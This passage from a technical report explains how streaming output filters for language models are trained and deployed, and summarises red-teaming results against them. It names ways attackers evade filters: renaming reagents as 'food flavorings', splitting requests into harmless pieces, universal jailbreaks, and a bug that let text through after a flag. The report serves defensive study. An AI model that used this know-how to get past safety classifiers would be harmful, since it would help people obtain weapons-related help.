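which is lowest at p = 0.5. Training therefore pushes the filter towards 50% on text that contains nothing harmful. If nine out of ten training responses with that opening turned harmful, it would push the filter towards 90%.

More careful labels help filters catch harmful responses earlier. Yu and colleagues trained SentGuard on prefixes with their own labels, choosing many from around the first unsafe sentence. On WildGuardTest, this raised the share of harmful responses caught within two sentences from 61% to 89%. Across five test sets, the finished filter caught 90.5% within two sentences and wrongly stopped 7.4% of safe responses (roughly 4% to 15%, depending on the set). Both catch rates cover only the first two sentences of a response, so they don't show how quickly the filter reacts when harm begins later.

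### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's first streaming filter still used whole-response labels. Sharma, Tong and colleagues built it to keep Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (*Constitutional Classifiers*, 2025). One classifier checks the prompt and another checks the response.

The training data is generated from a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what the model may and may not write. The example constitution for chemical weapons allows explanations of high-school chemistry but not instructions for purifying restricted chemicals. The team had a model that was not trained to be harmless write queries for every category, with harmful and harmless responses to each, and then removed accidental refusals. They expanded this set by translating the examples, paraphrasing them and wrapping them in known jailbreaks. They also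 used a model to generate new attacks and added a large amount of ordinary harmless text. If a new danger appears, they can change the rules and generate new data without waiting for real cases.

The response classifier is a language model with an extra output layer. After each token, this layer estimates the probability that the *complete* response will be harmful. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the software stops the response. The classifier keeps its earlier computations in memory, so it doesn't have to reprocess the whole text for each new token.

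The training loss is

L = λ × L(next token) + Σ BCE(y, p_t)

where y is 1 for a harmful response and 0 for a harmless one, p_t is the estimate after token t, and BCE is binary cross-entropy. The first term makes the classifier go on predicting text as well, which limits how far training can distort the original model. The constant λ sets its weight.

Two natural choices for p_t are the score at token t and the highest score so far, called the cumulative maximum. The cumulative maximum matches how the filter works in use, because one high score ends the response and later low scores can't bring it back. It also means that a brief false alarm on a harmless response keeps adding to the loss until the response ends. For example, if a harmless response gets scores of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2, the direct scores give losses of 0.11, 1.20 and 0.22, a total of 1.53. With the cumulative maximum, the third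 token also counts as 0.7, and the total rises to 2.51.

The drawback is that training then adjusts the classifier only through the highest-scoring token, which can make it unstable. Sharma and colleagues therefore blended the two:

p_t = (1 − ω) × (score at t) + ω × (highest score so far)

The weight ω rises steadily from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of training. This makes the classifier more cautious about isolated high scores, but doesn't solve the problem of shared openings, because each low score on the harmless first words of a harmful response still adds to the loss.

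An early prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, far too much for a real product. The team then wrote more rules about harmless content, reset the thresholds and switched to smaller classifiers. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, the improved system refused an extra 0.38%, or only about 19 conversations. The increase in refusals was more noticeable for chemistry questions. The system also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

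### Judging the response together with its prompt

The first system's response classifier scored responses without the prompt. An attacker could tell the model to call chemical reagents "food flavorings", so that the response appeared to be about cooking. In the January 2026 version, Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which scores the response together with the prompt as the model writes. People trying to defeat it found fewer serious weaknesses per attempt, but it used 50% more compute, mainly because the classifier was a larger model.

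To reduce the compute needed, the team put a smaller classifier in front of the larger one. It screens every exchange and passes the suspicious ones, about 10% of traffic, to the larger classifier for a decision. The small classifier can be allowed many false alarms because its flags lead to a second check, not a refusal. This system used less than a fifth as much compute as the exchange classifier. A newer version of the large classifier had already cut compute to a third, so the two-stage arrangement saved a little less than half of what remained.

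The next step was to replace the small classifier with an activation probe, which uses numbers that the main model computes anyway. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

p_t = σ(W · a_t + b)

Here a_t is the list of activations from all the model's layers at token t, W and b are learned, and σ converts a logit into a probability. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that such a probe on Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, would take about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running even a 4-billion-parameter model as a separate guard takes about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 20,000 times as many.

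A probe that reacted to every token separately would often react to noise, so during training the team averages the logits over 16 tokens. For example, if 15 tokens have a logit of −4 and one has 8, that one alone would give a probability of harm above 99.9%, but the average of −3.25 gives less than 4%. In use, the software keeps a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because this requires storing only one number.

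The loss also gives more weight to the positions where the probe is most confident of harm. With z_t as the averaged logit, the weight of position t is

w_t = e^(z_t/τ) / Σ e^(z_s/τ)

where the sum runs over all positions s in the response, and τ controls how strongly the weights favour the highest logits. The team set τ to 1. Take a harmful response with averaged logits of −3, −3 and 3. The last position gets 99.5% of the weight, and the total loss is only 0.06, compared with 2.05 if all positions counted equally. The probe can therefore call the opening harmless at almost no cost. If the same logits came from a harmless response, the loss would be 3.03, compared with 1.05 under equal weights. A confident false alarm is expensive, as it should be when one flag ends the response.

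The probe stopped more attacks than the small classifier and almost as many as the large one on about 7,000 stored exchanges from earlier attack tests, with thresholds set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations. It also raised more false alarms on harmless scientific questions. The probe and the large classifier tended to make different mistakes, so combining them worked better than using either alone. The team chose the weights for each combination on the same test data, which probably makes the combinations look slightly better than they are.

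In the final system, the probe watches every response and escalates an exchange to the large classifier when its score passes a threshold. The decision then depends on a weighted sum of the two logits:

z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

If the probe gives 2, suggesting the response may be harmful, and the classifier gives −3, suggesting it is harmless, the final score is −0.25. With a cut-off of zero, the response would continue.

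The team ran this system on a month of real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, in a "shadow deployment", which tests a system on live traffic without letting it act. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the system flagged 0.05% for refusal. More than 99% of the escalated exchanges would therefore have gone ahead. The paper compares all four systems, with the cost of the first set at 100:

| System | Relative compute cost | Refusals on real traffic |
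|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large classifier | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and large classifier together | 3.5 | 0.050% |

These compute figures are relative to the old safeguards, not to the main model. According to Anthropic's announcement, the final system adds roughly 1% compute when applied to Claude Opus 4. The announcement also reports an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% with the 2025 system to 0.05%. The table is probably a fairer comparison, since the team reimplemented the older design and set its threshold in a similar way, and there the drop is about a third. The final system refuses more often than the two before it, and its clear advantage is that it uses less compute.

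Even so, 0.05% is very low. It means 50 refusals in 100,000 queries, and some of those may have been correct. The narrow subject probably helps, because few ordinary conversations touch on weapons of mass destruction. A general guard also has to cover insults, crime and medical advice. The probe also works only with the model whose activations it was trained on.

### Marking the point where a response becomes harmful

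Several open filters need only the text. Qwen3Guard-Stream adds two small classifiers to the last layer of a Qwen3 model, one for the prompt and one for each token of the response. Each gives a risk level (safe, controversial or unsafe) and a category of harm.

To train the streaming version of Qwen3Guard, the developers had to find the first unsafe token in each harmful response. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes two tests for each token. In the first, several language models continue the response from that token, and Qwen3Guard-Gen, the version for complete text, judges the results. The token passes if at least 85% of the continuations are judged unsafe or controversial. Some models will write something harmful after almost any beginning, so in the second test a large model reads only the text up to that token and decides whether it is already unsafe. Tokens before the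 first one that passes both tests are labeled safe, and that token and all later ones get the label of the whole response.

In use, the filter flags a response only when it classifies two tokens in a row as unsafe or controversial, so a single odd score can't end the response. According to the report, Qwen3Guard-Stream scores about two points lower than the version that reads complete text. For the 8-billion-parameter models on English responses, the gap in average F1 is 2.8 points (81.1% against 83.9%).

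Li, Sheng and colleagues used a simpler labelling method for their Streaming Content Monitor. A language model labels each sentence, and every noun, verb and adjective in a harmful sentence counts as harmful. The filter stops the response once it has counted k harmful tokens, consecutive or not. In tests, raising k from 1 to 10 increased precision from about 84% to 98% and lowered recall from about 99% to 91%. An operator can choose a small k for a children's service and a larger one for customer support.

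The 7-billion-parameter version did better than the classifier trained on complete responses, even when that classifier could read the whole text. It stopped harmful responses after 18% of their tokens on average. But the test responses came from the same dataset as the training data and were labeled by the same method, so performance on other text may be lower. And 18% can be a lot of text. It is roughly 75 words in this dataset, where harmful responses average about 415 words.

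### Forecasting what comes next

A filter trained on boundary labels learns to recognise harm that has already appeared. StreamGuard, Kavumba and colleagues' filter, instead estimates how harmful the rest of the response is likely to be. A boundary filter may classify the prefix "To build a bomb, first you must" as safe because it contains no instructions yet. StreamGuard should give the same prefix a high score if most of the likely continuations are harmful.

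The training target for a prefix is the average harm score of M sampled continuations:

target = (1/M) × Σ harm(prompt, prefix + continuation m)

The team had four models write four continuations each, and Qwen3Guard scored the 16 results between 0 and 1. If 12 scored 1 and four scored 0, the target would be 0.75. An opening such as "The" gets a low target if most of its continuations are harmless, even when it comes from a harmful response. Each target is attached to a piece of text rather than a numbered token, so developers can reuse the targets for a model that splits words differently.

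Kavumba and colleagues tested the timing on 813 unsafe responses in which annotators had marked the sentence where harm begins. A stop counted as on time if it came by the end of that sentence.

| Filter (8 billion parameters) | On time | Late | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| StreamGuard | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, strict | 89.9% | 2.2% | 7.9% |

Both filters wrongly stopped about 4.5% of the safe responses in XSTest, so StreamGuard's better timing didn't come from stopping more safe responses. But the timing test has a serious weakness. The marked sentence is the first one in 91% of the examples, so a filter could do well by judging the prompt alone. The test gives little evidence about responses that turn harmful after several paragraphs.

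In principle, a filter that acts on likely continuations will sometimes stop a response that would have turned out fine. How often this happens depends on which models wrote the continuations used in training. That choice also affects how many unsafe responses the filter stops on time. StreamGuard stopped 93.8% of them when the continuations came only from one Llama model, but 85.9% when they came only from one Qwen model. Ideally, the continuations would come from the model the filter will protect, since a model that usually refuses after an alarming opening needs a less sensitive filter than one that usually complies.

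### A filter that judged the prompt instead of the response

HaloGuard 2.0 is a small open filter with 0.8 billion parameters. Each harmful response in its training data is labeled with an onset, the first character of the passage that makes it harmful. Tokens before the onset count as safe and the rest as unsafe. If a response opens with a refusal and then gives instructions anyway, the onset is where the instructions begin. Tokens close to the onset have more weight in the loss, so that the filter learns when to react.

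In the first round of training, this had little effect because about 98% of the 144,721 unsafe responses were harmful from the first token. Models that comply with a harmful request tend to start answering immediately, so the filter could classify most training examples correctly from the prompt alone.

Lenin and colleagues tested filters on 332 matched pairs, each with one prompt, one response that stays safe and one that turns harmful partway. A correct filter stops only the harmful response. The first model did this in 13.9% of pairs, stopped both responses in 45.8% and stopped neither in 40.4%. It never stopped only the safe one. A filter that read the responses badly would sometimes make that mistake, so this model was almost certainly reacting to the prompt, which both responses share. On the harmful responses, its first alarm typically came 40 tokens before the harmful content began.

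The developers first tried to fix the filter by relabelling some 19,000 borderline responses as safe. This halved the false positive rate, but recall fell by 17 points because the filter began to treat whole topics as safe. They then generated 106,043 new responses in which every safe response has an unsafe twin with the same prompt and similar wording and length. The same model wrote both twins so that the filter could not learn to tell them apart by writing style. About half of the unsafe twins begin with safe text, such as a caveat or a refusal.

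After training a copy of the filter on these pairs, the developers averaged its weights with those of the original. Average F1 on six test sets rose from 72.8% to 83.6%. The false positive rate fell from 23.0% to 14.3%, and recall rose from 69.8% to 80.5%. HaloGuard 2.0 thus has the same average F1 on these sets as the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Gen, which reads the complete response.

Those gains probably overstate the filter's improvement, because the developers decided which new responses to write by studying its errors on these same six test sets. They kept the test examples out of the training data, but the new responses target weaknesses the developers found on those tests. The filter also still misses 30% of the harmful responses in WildGuardTest.

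Averaging the weights also undid part of the repair. In an earlier round of the work, the averaged model had a recall of 47.6% at the onset of harm, while the retrained copy alone had 72.6%. However, the copy had a lower F1 on the six test sets (76.3% against 81.0%). An operator who mainly wants to catch harm that begins late in a response might accept the lower F1 and use the retrained copy alone.

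### When to stop

HaloGuard stops a response if one token scores at least 0.975 or if two tokens in a row score at least 0.70. The second condition resembles Qwen3Guard-Stream's rule of two flagged tokens in a row. The first covers very short answers, since a rule that needs two tokens can never stop a harmful answer of one token. The table compares HaloGuard's rule with one that needs two high scores in a row and one that, like the Streaming Content Monitor, counts high scores anywhere in the response. All three treat a score of 0.70 or higher as high.

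| Scores | HaloGuard 2.0 | Two in a row | Two in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05, 0.10, 0.98 | stops at token 3 | continues | continues |
| 0.20, 0.72, 0.81 | stops at token 3 | stops at token 3 | stops at token 3 |
| 0.30, 0.90, 0.40, 0.92, 0.35 | continues | continues | stops at token 4 |

The rules disagree most on the third sequence. Two isolated high scores may be noise, in which case the first two rules are right to ignore them, or they may mark the only alarming words in a harmful passage. A rule that counts high scores over the whole response also becomes more likely to stop a harmless response as the response gets longer.

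Speed also matters, because a filter that falls behind will either delay the text or let some of it through unchecked. HaloGuard's developers report that it takes 0.37 milliseconds per token when one graphics processor checks 64 responses at the same time. This is the time for each step, about 24 milliseconds, divided by the 64 responses. The filter can therefore keep up with a model that writes about 42 tokens a second in each response, but not with a much faster one. The developers expect further optimisation to speed up the checking of a single response. StreamGuard and the other filters in its comparison took between 2.4 and 9.5 milliseconds per decision.

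### Text that gets out before the stop

When a filter shows tokens immediately, the user has already received every token between the onset of harm and the alarm, as Lenin and colleagues note. They suggest a short buffer for the most severe kinds of content. A one-sentence buffer is enough only if the filter recognises the harm before that sentence ends. StreamGuard's figures give an idea of how often this happens. A stop that counted as on time would have kept at least part of the harmful sentence from the user, and adding a one-sentence buffer would have hidden all of it.

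The software around the filter also has to stop the response when the filter flags it. During tests of the first Constitutional Classifiers, one participant submitted what looked like a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats the safeguards on nearly every question in a field. Sharma and colleagues found that the classifier had correctly flagged the harmful content, but a deployment error had let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the flag, enough for a paragraph of instructions.

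## How safety filters hold up against people trying to defeat them

A filter's F1 score is measured on test examples that its developers or other researchers chose, but attackers choose their own. They can try hundreds of wordings and keep the one that works. If a filter stopped 99% of attempts and each attempt were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once. A skilled attacker may do better, because each failure gives a hint about what to try next.

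The damage from a successful attack depends on how much information the attacker can get with it. Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly every question in a field. Sharma and colleagues count a method as universal only if it works reliably and draws out highly detailed answers. Making a weapon takes many steps, and beginners can't tell a correct instruction from a wrong one, so they need accurate details for every step. If a beginner had an independent 60% chance of getting those details for each of ten steps, the chance of getting them for all ten would be about 0.6%. A universal jailbreak removes this protection, because the method that works for one step will probably work for the others.

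### The first Constitutional Classifiers

Red-teaming means paying or organising people to attack a safeguard to test how well it works. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to red-team the prototype of Anthropic's weapons filter, and about 183 took an active part. They offered up to $15,000 for a method that would get the model to answer ten forbidden questions. The participants knew how the system was built. They spent more than 3,000 hours on it, according to an estimate that relies partly on their own reports.

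A language model graded the answers against lists of key facts that the team had compiled from the answers of a model without safeguards. An answer counted as a success if it scored at least half as high as the unguarded model's answers. None of the 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions, though nine succeeded on more than six. When the team required as much detail as the unguarded model's answers contained, no report succeeded on more than five.

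The scores overstate how useful some of these successes were to an attacker. The best reports mostly exploited the grading, either with very long answers that happened to include many key facts or with questions so watered down that the answers were probably much less helpful. But the test also favoured the prototype, because this version refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. Anthropic later wrote that a bug bounty on the first generation of classifiers had produced one universal jailbreak. The 2025 paper reports none, so the two accounts probably cover different programmes.

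The team also replayed a random tenth of the participants' prompts to measure how much each safeguard helped. The unguarded model gave harmful answers to only about 16% of them, because many participants had changed the meaning of the questions to get past the filter. Safety training lowered this to 14%, adding a classifier on the prompt lowered it to 2%, and adding one on the response lowered it to 0.5%. The response classifier stopped about three-quarters of the attacks that had passed the other safeguards.

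A later version of the classifiers covered only chemical weapons and raised far fewer false alarms. Sharma and colleagues ran an automated test of it with 5,681 jailbreak attempts that used techniques absent from its training data. The model refused 14% of the attempts without the classifiers and over 95% with them. Anthropic reports that 4.4% still succeeded, which would be about 250 attempts. No single technique worked on all ten questions. But the attempts were fixed in advance, whereas a human attacker could have studied the successful ones and built on them.

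### Four systems and 21 serious failures

Cunningham and colleagues had human red-teamers attack each of the four systems described in the previous section, trying to get answers to eight questions. The researchers counted a "high-risk vulnerability" when a single attack got answers to more than five of the questions, again with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

The last column of the results table gives the range of underlying failure rates that fits each count. The ranges come from a standard Poisson calculation that treats attempts as independent.

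| System | Serious failures | Attempts | Failures per 1,000 attempts | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 0.010 to 0.032 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.001 to 0.032 |
| Small classifier, then large classifier | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.003 to 0.021 |
| Probe, then probe and large classifier together | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.0001 to 0.028 |

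The final system has the lowest rate, but that estimate is based on only one failure. Its interval overlaps most of the oldest system's interval. If the two systems had the same true rate, a result at least this favourable to the final system would occur about 15% of the time.

The evidence is stronger that the three newer systems, as a group, improved on the oldest. All three judge the response together with the prompt, and together they had eight failures in 993,000 attempts, less than half the oldest system's rate. If they were no better than the oldest, a difference this large in their favour would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. The evidence is too weak to rank the three newer systems against each other.

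Even these calculations overstate how certain the results are, because one person may make thousands of related attempts. The campaigns also differed. The oldest system protected Claude Sonnet 3.7, the next two Claude Opus 4, and the final one Claude Sonnet 4.5. For the last two campaigns, the researchers replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward to $35,000, and paid more for attacks that worked on every question and less for partial ones. Attempts in those campaigns also no longer used up a fixed allowance of credits. This may encourage people to make more careless attempts, which would lower the failure rate per thousand attempts without making the filter any stronger.

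Systems could also be compared by the time needed to find a failure. The final system's only failure took 30 hours to find, and the researchers note that every other system's fastest discovery took less time. However, the fastest of 13 discoveries will tend to be quicker than a single discovery. The two-stage system's five failures took an average of 33 hours each to find.

Four of the attacks on the oldest system worked on all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours. One attack on the exchange classifier also worked on all eight, after 100 hours. No participant found an attack that worked on all eight against the two-stage system or the final one.

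The bounty programme's 569,000 attempts on the two-stage system produced no universal jailbreak, but experts outside the programme found some using automated tools and a lot of effort. A bounty that finds no universal jailbreak is therefore weak evidence of what a more skilled team could do, including against the final system. Cunningham and colleagues don't say whether the same experts attacked that system.

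### Evasion can make the answers worse

Attacks that get past a filter can make the model's answers worse. Many require the model to piece together a scattered request or disguise its output, and this extra work makes mistakes more likely. Cunningham and colleagues measured the effect on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% correctly, but under two such attacks it answered 32.3% and 49% correctly. Random guessing would average 25%.

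That is a serious obstacle for someone who can't check the answers, because instructions with several wrong steps may be useless or dangerous to follow. An expert could spot some of the errors but also needs less help from the model.

The gap between the two attacks is worrying, though. As the researchers point out, it suggests that attackers can find methods that preserve more of the model's ability. A more capable model may also handle the extra work better, so these figures from Claude Opus 4 may overstate the protection today.

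### Open guard models on unfamiliar prompts

Most operators use general guard models that haven't gone through anything like Anthropic's red-teaming. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten of these models in November 2025. It used 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones, many of which presented a harmful request as ordinary professional work.

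Qwen3Guard-8B was the most accurate overall, but its accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. WildGuard's accuracy fell from 87.1% to 41.5%, and Llama Guard 3's from 51.1% to 24.8%.

Part of the fall comes from the mix of prompts. About 500 of the public prompts are harmless, while a guard should refuse about 135 of the 145 new ones. A guard that lets nearly everything through will therefore score much better on the public set. Young's totals make it possible to estimate the results for harmful prompts alone:

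| Guard | Harmful public prompts caught | Harmful new prompts caught |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | about 91% | about 30% |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | about 22% | about 20% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 (5B) | about 50% | about 48% |

Llama Guard 3 did poorly on both sets and only slightly worse on the new prompts, while Qwen3Guard did much worse on the new prompts than on the public ones. Young suggests that guards may have been trained on the public prompts or very similar ones, but notes that the test can't prove this. The new prompts may also be harder.

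Young recommends choosing guards by how little their performance drops on new prompts, but a small drop is no advantage if the guard performs poorly to begin with. This criterion would favour IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2, which caught only about half of the harmful prompts in either set and handled only 66% of the harmless ones correctly.

The 145 new prompts are also a small and unusual sample. Each score has a margin of error of about 8 points. Young wrote the prompts to get past guards, and all of them are single messages in English. Some of the labels are also debatable. For example, one prompt presented as a hard-to-detect attack is a general question about how to protect against social engineering (manipulating people into giving up information), which many operators would want their assistant to answer.

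Young, like Artificial Analysis, tested the guards only on prompts, so the results don't show how many harmful responses the guards would have caught. This is the main limitation in applying the results to output filters.

Two of the guards, NVIDIA's Nemotron-Safety-8B and Granite Guardian 3.2, also sometimes answered the user's request instead of classifying it, in 13.6% and 11.1% of cases respectively. An operator can limit the damage by never showing the guard's text to users and by blocking whenever the guard gives no verdict.

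### Why a complete filter may be impossible

Better training could improve all these results, but there are theoretical reasons to think that no filter will stop everything. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue in *LLM Censorship* that no algorithm can always decide whether a text has a forbidden meaning, which rules out what Amer and colleagues call an exact filter. The difficulty is that a user can instruct the model to write in a way that hides the meaning from anyone who sees only the response.

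They also argue that even a filter that judged every response perfectly would not be enough. Harmful knowledge often consists of pieces that are harmless on their own, and a user can ask for them separately and combine them. This argument assumes that the filter judges each response in isolation and that the user knows which pieces to ask for, though many beginners would not.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some language models, no efficient filter can distinguish certain harmful prompts from harmless ones. The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which take a certain minimum time to solve, however many computers work on them in parallel. Operators want a filter to use much less computing time than the model it protects, so the model may have time to work out something that the filter can't. The paper also proves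 a similar result for output filters in one natural setting.

These theorems show that such models and prompts exist, but not how often real attackers would find them or whether any particular commercial model is vulnerable in this way. They also apply only to filters without access to the model's internals. Anthropic's activation probe has that access, so the proof doesn't cover it, though this doesn't guarantee that the probe works.

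The proofs also assume that certain cryptographic problems are hard. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how slowly computers must solve a logic problem called 3-SAT, according to *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (The New York Times, 2026). This doesn't overturn the filter theorems, because cryptography can survive algorithms that are faster than exponential if they are still too slow to be practical. A proof that P equals NP would do far more damage, but nobody has found one.

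There is still some doubt about the proof. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement on advances in cryptography that they had restricted access to weaknesses they had found, so outsiders can't check whether any of these weaknesses affect time-lock puzzles. If one did, the proof would need a different puzzle. Even if every such proof failed, someone would still have to show that a good filter exists.

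The usual reply to the impossibility results is that a filter only has to be hard to defeat, not perfect. Anthropic takes this view in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It accepts that full robustness is probably impossible and aims to make jailbreaks difficult, limit what each one unlocks, and find the serious ones before criminals do. The red-teaming supports part of this argument, since successful attacks often took tens of hours and the answers could lose accuracy.

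A jailbreak method has to be discovered only once. If it then spreads online, later users can apply it with almost no effort. Anthropic's proposed scale for rating jailbreaks takes this into account. Its criteria are how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many tasks it works for, how much effort an attack takes, and how easily others can obtain the method. Filters that make attacks harder are therefore most useful when the operator also notices new methods and blocks them quickly.

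### Safeguards on the models of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both use a first check that takes little compute to select content for closer inspection. OpenAI's 2025 documents on ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, describe a fast classifier that detects whether content is about biology. If it is, a second classifier that uses more compute examines it. Anthropic's first stage checks for signs of a jailbreak instead. A topic check is easier to define, but it sends many harmless biology questions to the second stage and may miss conversations in which the user disguises the topic.

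Anthropic also varies the safeguards by customer. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes one model released under two names in June 2026. Fable 5 was for general use, while Mythos 5, with some safeguards removed, went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. When Fable 5's safeguards trigger, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic set the classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin. It reported that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions.

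That is far more often than the weapons filter, which refused 0.05% of queries, though a session can contain many queries. Cybersecurity is harder to filter because attackers and defenders ask many of the same questions. Someone looking for a flaw in a program may want to exploit the flaw or fix it.

Before the launch, Anthropic judged that breaking the cyber safeguards was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that within days a hacker claimed to have broken them, and Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak. Such disputes are hard to settle because, as Anthropic notes, there is no agreed way to describe how severe a jailbreak is.

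In a second case, Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. After the US government learned of this, it barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone on June 12.

Anthropic then found that several weaker models, including some from other companies, could produce the same results, so the method gave attackers little new. It still trained another classifier, which blocks the method more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless coding requests. The government lifted the restrictions on June 30. The episode shows that even a minor jailbreak can do a lot of harm to a company and its customers when people disagree about how serious it is.

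In November, Anthropic again released a single model under two names, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, and organisations doing beneficial work in either field can apply for Mythos, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). This reduces the harm from false alarms, because a security company that the filters would constantly interrupt can use Mythos instead. But part of the protection then depends on checking applicants properly, which classifier scores don't measure.

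Later that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had paused general releases of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes him as saying the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". Risk can grow even if a filter's failure rate stays the same, because each successful attack on a more capable model can do more harm.

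## Choosing among several candidate responses

The filters described so far check one response and either deliver or block it. An operator can also generate several responses to the same prompt with the model and deliver the best one. This takes more computation, but it can replace a wrong answer with a right one, which a filter alone cannot do.

### Having a right answer and recognising it

Suppose a model answers a question correctly 30% of the time. If its attempts are independent, the chance that ten are all wrong is 0.7 to the tenth power, or about 3%, so at least one is right about 97% of the time. Researchers call this second figure pass@k, where k is the number of attempts, and *Which Answers Agree?* (2026) distinguishes it from the accuracy of the answer a selection method picks. An operator who picks one of the ten at random is still right only 30% of the time, and doing better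 depends on recognising the right answer.

The 97% applies to a single question that the model has a 30% chance of getting right on each attempt, not to a model that averages 30% over many questions. If a model has a 60% chance on each attempt for half of the questions and no chance for the rest, it also averages 30%, but ten attempts per question will produce a right answer for only about half of the questions.

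In *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger*, Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) had small open models answer each question four times, then compared the most common answer with the best one available. Always choosing the best answer instead of the most common one would have raised scores by 6 percentage points on GSM8K (school maths), 12 on MATH-500 (competition maths) and 18 on JEEBench (questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam).

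### Majority voting

Majority voting, also called self-consistency, returns the most common final answer among the candidates. It needs no second model, only software that checks whether two answers are the same. It suits questions with short, definite answers rather than tasks like writing a cover letter, where all the candidates will differ and none can win a majority by repetition.

Voting works well when the wrong answers are scattered. If the right answer comes up 30% of the time and no wrong answer comes up more than 10%, the right one will win almost any large vote. But if one mistake comes up 40% of the time, it will usually win, and more samples make this more likely. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, recommends voting for arithmetic and symbolic problems, where different lines of reasoning can lead to the same answer, and warns that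 voting can reinforce a misconception the samples share.

Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, tested voting on the 198 graduate-level science questions of GPQA Diamond. Two small models answered each question at least 64 times. Voting over 64 answers raised average accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama 3 8B. Yet it lowered the chance of a right answer on 57% of the questions for Qwen and 66% for Llama. The average still rose because voting greatly increased that chance on a few questions, by up to 70 percentage points. These are weak models on a hard test. A stronger model's most common answer would be wrong on fewer questions, but voting would still lower its accuracy on those.

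An operator can save computation by stopping sampling once enough samples agree. In Bahuguna's tests, one rule stopped after eight samples if at least 75% of them gave the same answer, and otherwise went on to 64. It was about as accurate as always using 64 and needed 63% to 71% as many samples. Disagreement among the samples can also be a sign that the answer is unreliable.

### Weighting votes by confidence

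A confidence-weighted vote gives more influence to samples that seem more certain. Each answer's total is the sum of the weights of the samples that reached it:

total(a) = Σ w_i, over all samples i whose answer is a

Suppose the answer is "12" in three samples, with weights of 0.30, 0.35 and 0.30, and "15" in two others, with weights of 0.90 and 0.80. A plain vote selects 12, but a weighted vote selects 15 because its weights add up to 1.70, compared with 0.95 for 12.

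Weighting the votes helps only if right samples tend to have higher weights than wrong samples *for the same question*. Bahuguna tested this on Qwen2.5-7B, measuring confidence by comparing the probability of the option letter the model chose with that of the next most likely letter. Right answers had somewhat higher confidence than wrong ones over the whole test, but there was no clear difference within a single question. Even in samples that disagreed with the most common answer, the chosen letter was typically hundreds of millions of times more probable than the runner-up. With such weights, a weighted vote would usually pick the same answer as a plain one. The result comes from one small model, so operators should check whether right samples have higher weights within each question on their own model before adding weights.

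Choosing the sample the model gave the highest probability can be less accurate than voting. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) compared the two methods on questions where the samples included both right and wrong answers. On Countdown, a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a target, the most probable sample was right 75.7% of the time and voting 75.3%. On GSM8K, the figures were 63.1% and 75.4%. A verifier trained for the task did far better than either method on Countdown, with an error rate of 3.1%, but beat voting by just one percentage point on GSM8K.

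### Best-of-N with a reward model

For a cover letter or a summary, an operator can use a reward model, which learns from people's choices between pairs of responses. It gives each response a score r, and developers usually train it so that

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If response A scores one point higher than response B, the reward model predicts that people will prefer A 73% of the time. Best-of-N sampling generates N responses, scores them and returns the highest-scoring one.

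Even with a perfect scorer, generating more candidates brings diminishing returns. If response quality follows a normal distribution, the best of 4 candidates is on average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 16 is 1.77 above, and the best of 64 is 2.34 above, so each fourfold increase in candidates adds less than the one before. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proves that, in a simple model of this kind, the gain from N candidates grows no faster than the square root of 2 log N.

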